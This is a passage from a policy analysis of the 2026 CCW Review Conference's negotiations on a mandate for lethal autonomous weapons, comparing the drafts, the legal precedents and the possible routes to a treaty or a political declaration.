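On Tuesday Pakistan told the conference that it faced "one defining decision" that would determine the convention's credibility. The conference did not reach that decision until Saturday morning. Løvold's is the most detailed public account of the closed meetings. He works for an organisation that wants a treaty and relies partly on unnamed delegates, but the successive drafts he quotes fit the news agencies' shorter reports.

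| When | Task proposed for the group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", with "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" as the product |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a "protocol" |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" |
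| Later still | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening the drafters had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark words that delegations have not agreed on. One of the alternatives, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate. Under that wording, the group would have spent two more years on the task it had just finished.

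Delegates also disagreed about what a protocol would be for. Under a heavily qualified sentence in Thursday's draft, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". Friday's "framework protocol" would similarly have specified and codified IHL, added measures to help states apply it, and developed the law further "where appropriate". According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The CCW is already a framework treaty, so adding a framework protocol to it would have postponed the specific rules again.

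A mix of binding and non-binding provisions was easier to understand. Switzerland's delegate had said in September that his country wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Such a text could make the ban on unlawful weapons a treaty obligation and leave the advice on testing as a recommendation. The phrase "with the presumption of a protocol" would have helped supporters of a protocol, because anyone who wanted a weaker form would have had to argue for it. The drafters dropped the presumption first, and by two in the morning they had also dropped the reference to binding provisions.

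At that point the draft no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later the draft contained neither phrase. Thoeni, the conference president, also said that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

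Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible, and there is good evidence that both opposed a binding protocol. But the evidence on the last two changes points mainly to Russia. American resistance probably mattered more at an earlier stage, when the majority was still offering successive versions to win both governments' support.

Delegates told each other in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Whether or not this was true, it gave Russia a strong bargaining position, because other delegations could not persuade a diplomat who had no authority to agree, and by Friday night Moscow had little time to reconsider. The supporters of a protocol could only lower their demands or let the group end. They lowered their demands at least five times between Friday afternoon and 3:30 a.m., and the talks finished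 after 4 a.m.

### The mandate of 21 November

The new task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Thoeni told reporters that this work "should be conducted over the next two years". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, accordingly writes that the 128 countries will continue talks until 2028.

A comparison with the group's 2021 and 2023 mandates shows which parts have changed. The 2021 wording comes from the United Nations (2022).

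| | December 2021 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "further consider and formulate" | "elaborate" |
| Product | "possible measures" | "a set of elements of an instrument" and "other possible measures" | "an instrument" |
| Decision rule | "by consensus" | "by consensus" | "by consensus" |
| Legal form | Open | "without prejudging its nature" | Open, with a recommendation due from the group |
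| Time | One year | Until the Seventh Review Conference | Two years |

Most of the argument on the last night was about the verb, but "elaborate" had been in the 2021 mandate before "formulate" replaced it, and it does not exclude a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting binding treaty in December 2024. Russia evidently has no general objection to the word "elaborate" in a mandate to write a treaty. However, the 2019 resolution used the word "convention", so every delegation knew from the first day that it was writing a treaty.

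The product named in the mandate has changed more than the verb. "Possible measures" could have meant almost anything, and the "elements" of 2023 were only materials for an agreement. The new mandate refers to an instrument, which is the agreement itself. In 2028 the group will therefore not be able to claim success by handing over another list of paragraphs, as it could in September 2026. This is the new mandate's main advance, and supporters of a treaty won it even though they lost the words they fought hardest for.

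The phrase still commits states only to letting the group work on a complete text for two years. They have not agreed to accept that text or make it binding, and a political declaration or a code of conduct would also count as an instrument. The drafting also requires consensus.

The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is probably more serious than the change of verb. Those words would have required the instrument to forbid some things and limit others. They are also part of the CCW's full name, so it is odd for a party to the CCW to reject them. Without them, Russia can argue that an instrument explaining how existing law applies would fulfil the mandate. Thoeni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which states may use under regulation. That describes the two-tier approach, but it was the president's explanation to a journalist, and the words that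 would have supported it had been removed from the draft about an hour before the end.

The 2023 mandate left the instrument's legal form open by not prejudging its nature. Under the new mandate, the group must make a recommendation on legal form. This officially puts on the agenda a question that India, Russia and the United States could previously avoid. But the group will also decide on its recommendation by consensus. Løvold expects more delaying tactics when a later CCW meeting considers adopting the result as a "binding protocol". A government that opposes a binding protocol will therefore have at least two chances to block it, first in the group and then at that meeting.

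The mandate does not allow for the 25 days in a single year that the seven governments wanted in order to reach a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Two years gives the group a more realistic amount of time to deal with the subjects France and the United States listed, but it also gives opponents more time to wait.

### Endorsing the September elements

The expert group had also recommended that the conference "consider and endorse" its elements. On the morning of 21 November, none of Reuters, AFP and Løvold reported that the conference had done so. Their accounts cover the mandate for future work, which the conference could have adopted with or without endorsing the group's text.

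In the September statements, Russia hoped that the conference would endorse the report, and India asked for the elements to be endorsed. Panama and Mexico, which support a treaty, spoke only of taking note of them. In diplomatic language, endorsing a text means approving it, while taking note of it means only acknowledging that it exists.

Their caution made sense, because endorsement would have given the text more authority. Panama's delegate regretted "very important gaps" in it, and Brazil's complained that it no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Negotiators who later tried to restore that ban would have had to explain why they were departing from a text the parties had just approved. The same gaps appealed to Russia, because the elements restate existing law and leave most choices about control to each government.

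Austria nevertheless wanted the conference both to endorse the report and then to use the elements as the basis for negotiations. This was also reasonable, because without endorsement a government could treat the September paragraphs as one proposal among several and try to start again. The recommendation's qualifier, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", would have reduced the risk for Panama and the benefit for Russia.

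### A "significant achievement" or a minimal consensus

Thoeni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and proof that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". In a statement, the Swiss foreign ministry spoke of a "significant step forward" and described the mandate as one to "begin drafting" an instrument. The statement appears in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026), a post by a law professor in Lausanne. Neither verdict came from a neutral observer, since a Swiss ambassador had presided.

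Ziegler's headline comes from the swissinfo report. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

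Calling the mandate "empty" goes too far. The group exists again, must produce a complete text, and can no longer avoid the question of legal form. Without an agreement on Saturday morning, there would have been no group and no date for another meeting on the subject. But the campaigners are right that nothing in the mandate makes a binding result more likely than a non-binding one. The governments that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them in the same way in 2028.

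In 2021, Stop Killer Robots said that the group's "ambiguous mandate" to elaborate possible measures fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed. Judged by its demand for treaty negotiations, the coalition was right, because they still had not begun five years later. The text nevertheless improved under the weak mandate, as the group went on to agree its 2023 conclusions and then the much more detailed elements of 2026. Armies kept acquiring the weapons during that time.

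A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". For the majority, this is the fairest of the verdicts. It is not a fair verdict from Russia's point of view, because Russia went into the week wanting a forum for discussion and got a mandate that its delegates can read as providing one.

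## Turning the text into a treaty

The group could finish a complete instrument by 2028, but its mandate does not make that instrument a treaty. Governments could write binding rules in the CCW or outside it, or they could settle for a political declaration. How hard they push for a treaty will depend on whether they think existing law is already sufficient.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that international humanitarian law binds the people who use a weapon, whatever the weapon is. That law already forbids aiming a cruise missile at a hospital, for example, without a separate treaty on cruise missiles. A government that ignores that rule would probably ignore a new protocol too, so sceptics would rather see states obey existing law.

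Russia also argues that autonomy can reduce harm. An uncrewed weapon can wait for a better view of its target because no pilot is in danger, and it does not fire out of fear or revenge. A munition that recognises a tank may do less damage than the shells an army would otherwise fire at the same field. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions gives this last point some support, because it exempts a small class of munitions whose submunitions can each detect and engage a single target.

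But that exemption applies only if the munition contains fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms and able to destroy or deactivate itself electronically. States kept the benefit of the sensors by specifying what the weapon had to do. If autonomy protects civilians under certain conditions, a treaty on LAWS could likewise require those conditions.

Austria's best argument is about cases where careful lawyers disagree. Suppose two armies have the same munition and know that one in three of its strikes will hit a civilian vehicle. One army narrows the search area, but the other, short of time, does not. Both can say they took every feasible precaution. Such cases will become more common because, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what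 will be struck". The people who set the weapons' limits beforehand will have to make more of the legal judgements, and IHL has few rules on how tight those limits must be.

The history of blinding lasers shows that a general rule can leave this kind of gap. In 1988 a legal memorandum for the US Army concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against enemy personnel, while Sweden thought blinding people would cause unnecessary suffering. Both governments accepted the ban on unnecessary suffering, but only a specific protocol settled what the ban meant for lasers.

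A treaty would be useful if it were precise, but a sceptic can object that one drafted by consensus would only repeat the general words. The September text supports this objection. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the ICRC's delegate called the text "a missed opportunity" because it recalls general principles without giving developers and users the operational guidance they need.

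The United States is closer to Austria on this question than its votes suggest. In September its delegate wanted the group to spend more time on how existing rules apply to LAWS and on which specific measures states should take, thereby conceding that the general rules need more detail. The two countries disagree mainly about whether that detail should be binding, whereas Russia sees no need for new restrictions.

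Autonomous weapons also face a moral objection that better compliance with IHL would not resolve. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). In 2023 Egypt's delegate told a UN committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, even if it could determine what is legal (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). Governments that hold this view need new law, because IHL does not explicitly prohibit letting a machine choose whom to kill.

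On balance, Austria is right that there is a gap. Whether a treaty would fill it depends on how precise the treaty is and which states join, but greater precision makes it harder to persuade states to join.

### Making a protocol inside the CCW

A CCW protocol has to pass through five steps.

| Step | Who acts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the instrument | Expert group, by 2028 | Consensus |
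| Recommend its legal form | Expert group | Consensus |
| Adopt it as a protocol | A meeting or conference of the parties | Consensus |
| Accept it | Each state, by its own procedure | Written notice to the UN Secretary-General |
| Enter into force | Automatic | Six months after the twentieth notice |

A single objector can stop the process at any of the first three steps, but not at the last two. Twenty states would probably accept a protocol on LAWS quickly, and a state that accepts it later would be bound six months after giving notice. A state that wants to leave must normally give a year's notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict is over.

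#### The blinding-laser protocol, 1986 to 1998

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of blinding lasers at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held expert meetings on it between 1989 and 1991. Government experts began preparing the CCW's First Review Conference in early 1994 and finished in January 1995. The United States had resisted a ban, but in early September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September and adopted the protocol on 13 October. The twentieth state gave notice in January 1998 that it would be bound by the protocol, which entered into force on 30 July that year.

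Delegates in Vienna adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in less than three weeks, after nine years of persuasion. The Pentagon's change of policy probably mattered more than anything they did there. The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. It forbids using and transferring the banned weapons but not making or storing them. Even so, the United States did not join until 2009.

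A comparable event for autonomous weapons would be for the United States or Russia to renounce some kind of system, such as drones that search for human targets, but neither has done so.

#### From an "instrument" to Protocol V

Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war, is a more encouraging precedent. In December 2002 the parties told a group of experts to negotiate "an instrument", without specifying a protocol. The parties adopted the result as a binding protocol at an ordinary annual meeting on 28 November 2003. They could therefore adopt a protocol on LAWS in late 2028 without waiting for the next regular review conference in 2031. However, the 2002 mandate contained the word "negotiate", which Russia kept out of the new one.

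Protocol V also has a technical annex of best practices that states follow voluntarily. Norway's delegate wanted something similar for LAWS in September, with prohibitions and regulations alongside guidelines. This structure might make a protocol easier for the United States to accept, since the most detailed provisions could remain voluntary. The delegate also cited the mandates on explosive remnants as a model for adding meetings of specialists to the negotiations.

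Protocols IV and V each took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in the autumn of 2031.

#### Who would be bound

Under Article 7 of the convention, a protocol applies between the states that have accepted it, even if another party to the conflict has not. If Ukraine joined a protocol on LAWS and Russia did not, Ukraine would have no duties under it towards Russia unless Russia agreed to apply it. This makes joining less risky, because a government does not have to give up a weapon that its enemy keeps. But the protocol might not apply in the wars where armies use these weapons most.

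#### Calling a conference by majority

*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) describes how states could use Article 8 if the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate. One or more states would send a written proposal to the Secretary-General, who would ask all the parties for their views. If at least 65 of them agreed, he would have to convene a negotiating conference open to every state.

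Supporters may already have enough votes to call a conference under Article 8. In August Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, one more than the article requires, and Automated Decision Research's count reached 70 in early September. But these parties had called for talks within the CCW, and some of them might not vote to override Russia. Even if the conference took place, a single objection could probably stop it from adopting a protocol. Every state could take part, so the objection could come from Iran or North Korea.

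### Making a treaty elsewhere

Governments have twice left the CCW to ban a weapon that it had only restricted or had failed to deal with.

In May 1996 the CCW's member countries agreed on stricter rules for landmines but not a ban. On 5 October that year, at the end of a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban they had not yet negotiated. Austria supplied the first draft. When delegates met in Oslo in September 1997 to finish the text, they could decide by a two-thirds vote under their rules. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and gave up on the treaty when the others refused.

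Norway followed the same method for cluster munitions. In November 2006, a CCW conference declined to open negotiations on a treaty. In February 2007, 46 governments met in Oslo and committed to finishing one by the end of 2008.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 October 1996 | 23 February 2007 |
| Text adopted | 18 September 1997 | 30 May 2008 |
| Opened for signature | 3 December 1997 | 3 December 2008 |
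| From launch to signature | 14 months | 21 months |
| Entry into force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 |
| Major military powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six |

Both treaties are much stricter than a CCW protocol is likely to be. Their members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the banned weapon, so they remain bound even against an enemy that has not joined. They must also destroy their stocks by a deadline and report every year. Delegates could agree to these terms because the governments least willing to accept them had no veto.

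#### What the absence of the major powers cost

The treaties had some influence on states that did not join. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia has used both weapons there.

Members can also leave a treaty, and the pressure to do so is greatest when war with a non-member seems close. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty. They withdrew from it because of the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

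This problem would be worse for autonomous weapons. By the 1990s many armies thought they could do without anti-personnel mines, but armies today are buying more autonomy every year. Ukraine might otherwise support strict rules, but it is fighting a larger army and would find it hard to give up the weapons unilaterally. Campaigners could also show photographs of people injured by mines, whereas it is harder to show that software, and not its operator, caused a particular death.

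South Korea's delegate gave another reason for caution in September, arguing that efforts in several forums could undermine the coherence of the rules. This is a fair concern if an outside treaty and a later CCW text define LAWS differently. But armies have operated under overlapping rules on mines since 1999, when the mine ban treaty took effect alongside the CCW's amended protocol, and a state that has joined both follows the stricter one.

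#### A mandate from the General Assembly

Supporters could also ask the UN General Assembly to convene the negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to hold a conference, and delegates adopted that treaty by 122 votes to 1 on 7 July 2017. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

The advantages of this route over a conference called by willing states are UN rules of procedure, UN staff and an invitation to every UN member. It would give a full role to Egypt, Indonesia and other countries outside the CCW. But opponents could also attend and slow the talks, although they could not veto the result if the rules allowed a vote.

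### Four years of votes in New York

The Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 UN members, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly normally votes in December. The figures show votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
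| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | Normally in December |

The resolutions have gradually gone further. The first, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called the Assembly's first on "killer robots", acknowledged "serious challenges and concerns" and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second provided for talks in New York that included all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The third urged the CCW to complete the elements with a view to negotiations. In October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, 163 states supported the fourth in the First Committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

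Support is very broad but has not grown. The resolution received one fewer vote in favour in committee in 2026 than in 2023. Comparing a committee vote with a vote of the full Assembly can suggest a false trend, because attendance differs. The 2023 resolution lost twelve votes in favour between the committee vote in November and the Assembly vote in December, without any sign of a change in policy.

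States can vote for these resolutions without supporting a treaty. Campaigners count 130 states that want a binding instrument, so at least 33 of the 163 states that voted in favour are not on that list.

Opponents have used the votes to defend their positions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the draft in the 2023 committee vote, while China, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained (Computer Weekly). Russia also opposed several individual paragraphs, according to the UN General Assembly record. The United States has also become more hostile to UN work on related subjects. It voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it saw as a step on the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global governance (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

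None of these votes binds the CCW. The Assembly can recommend action to governments, but the CCW is a separate treaty whose parties make decisions by consensus. More than sixty UN members do not belong to it. A state that belongs to both can vote for negotiations in New York and then accept a weaker mandate in Geneva, as most such states did in November.

The Assembly could go beyond recommendations and convene a negotiating conference itself. If it treated this as an important question, it would need a two-thirds majority of the states voting for or against. In December 2025, 164 states voted in favour and 6 against. If 50 supporters had switched sides, the result would have been 114 to 56, still just over two-thirds. But many supporters prefer the CCW, and a resolution that created a rival process would lose some of their votes.

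### Settling for a political declaration

A political declaration is a public promise to follow certain practices. It needs no ratification and takes effect as soon as governments endorse it. The expert group could produce one under its new mandate, as the United States would prefer. A group of governments could also write one outside the CCW.

The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas is the closest precedent. Ireland began consultations in November 2019, and more than eighty states endorsed the declaration in Dublin three years later, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Russia did not endorse it, even though it was non-binding, and neither did China, India or Israel. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called proposals to discuss the same subject in the CCW "untenable", saying existing rules were sufficient.

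A non-binding text is easier to write than a treaty but does not guarantee wider participation. The United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty governments have endorsed it, though not Russia, China or India. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments attending supported a joint statement on military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

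A declaration on LAWS would be most useful for subjects such as testing, training, software updates and operational logs. Governments might promise more detail if a mistake would not put them in breach of a treaty. The voluntary exchanges on national practice that the United States proposed in September would also fit in a declaration.

A declaration would be a much weaker ban than a treaty. A government could stop following it after an election or in the first week of a war, and other states could complain but not claim a breach of the law. Opponents of a treaty could also use it to argue that the work was finished. But a declaration can prepare the way for binding rules, much as the Pentagon's renunciation of blinding lasers did in 1995, if it sets a clear limit that governments can later write into a treaty.

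### Comparing the three routes

The next table compares the routes using the precedents.

| | CCW protocol | Treaty outside the CCW | Political declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Adoption in late 2028 at the earliest, in force around 2031 | Signature 14 to 21 months after launch, in force 15 to 20 months later | Up to about three years, with no ratification |
| Content | Whatever the least willing party accepts | Probably strict, if supporters can vote | Possibly detailed, but only promises |
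| Participation | Best chance of binding the major powers | Probably without most of them | Perhaps the United States, probably not Russia |
| Enforcement | Binding between members, with no inspectors | Binding on members in every war, with any reporting duties they agree | Political pressure only |

None of the routes solves the problem of verification. Inspectors can count landmines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could quickly turn one into the other. Any agreement would rely heavily on national reviews, logs and leaks, so a treaty would need clear duties to keep records and investigate. Whether the rules are binding still matters, because a treaty gives members a legal claim against a member that breaches it and may give domestic courts a rule to apply.

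The speed figures assume that a new treaty would move as fast as the old ones. If supporters launched an outside process in January 2027, states could sign the treaty between March and October 2028, and it would take effect between mid-2029 and mid-2030. If they waited for the CCW to fail in November 2028, each step would come almost two years later. The treaty would take effect at about the same time as a CCW protocol would have if the talks had succeeded.

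Whether the chance of a CCW protocol is worth that delay depends on the rule. Limits on time, area and target types would be most valuable if the United States, Russia and China observed them, and no other route has a better chance of binding all three. But Russia and the United States show no sign of accepting a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so the states that want one would gain little by waiting for them. Those states could agree to a ban among themselves while continuing to negotiate the other rules in Geneva.

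Stop Killer Robots goes further, arguing that starting negotiations matters more than where they are held, and that one year would be enough to complete them. That is optimistic but possible for a group of like-minded states, as the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons showed. A year would probably not be enough to persuade a reluctant military power, and the campaign's paper accepts that some states may not join.

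### Signs of failure in 2027 and 2028

The first evidence of whether the route is working will be procedural. If Russia repeats its conditions on observers and the group loses most of its first session in 2027, delegations will have less time than the mandate provides for. Trouble finding a chair or paying for the meetings would have the same effect. Delay alone would not prove that the route had failed, since the previous group also started slowly and still produced a text.

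Whether there is a complete draft by the end of 2027 is a better test. In den Bosch proposed his first draft in 2024 and needed about two more years to get an agreed text. His successor will start from the September elements but will have only one year left after 2027. Even a complete draft will put the group on course for another restatement of existing law if it contains no prohibitions and leaves out both predictability and the review of modified weapons.

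Opponents of a treaty can delay the group's recommendation on legal form by insisting on finishing every other paragraph first. If delegations have not seriously discussed legal form by the middle of 2028, they will probably run out of time or recommend that a later meeting decide. A recommendation for a non-binding instrument would be a success for Russia and the United States, but it would prevent governments that want a treaty from getting one through the CCW, at least for some years.

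Moderate governments may give a better indication than Austria or Russia of whether states will negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. France, Germany, Brazil and South Africa all want to work in the CCW. If any of them openly discussed another forum, an outside treaty would become much more credible, because it would no longer look like a project of the states with the least to give up. The General Assembly resolutions of 2027 and 2028 could also point to an outside treaty if their sponsors stopped encouraging the CCW and asked the Assembly to convene a conference.

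The best sign that the route was working would be a major power renouncing a type of autonomous weapon or proposing treaty language of its own. A request to extend the mandate in late 2028 would be harder to interpret. It might be justified if the protocol were almost finished, but not if the text were still full of disputed wording in brackets. Governments that had lost patience by then could start their own process without waiting for another meeting. Norway announced its process on cluster munitions on the last day of the CCW conference that had declined to negotiate a treaty.
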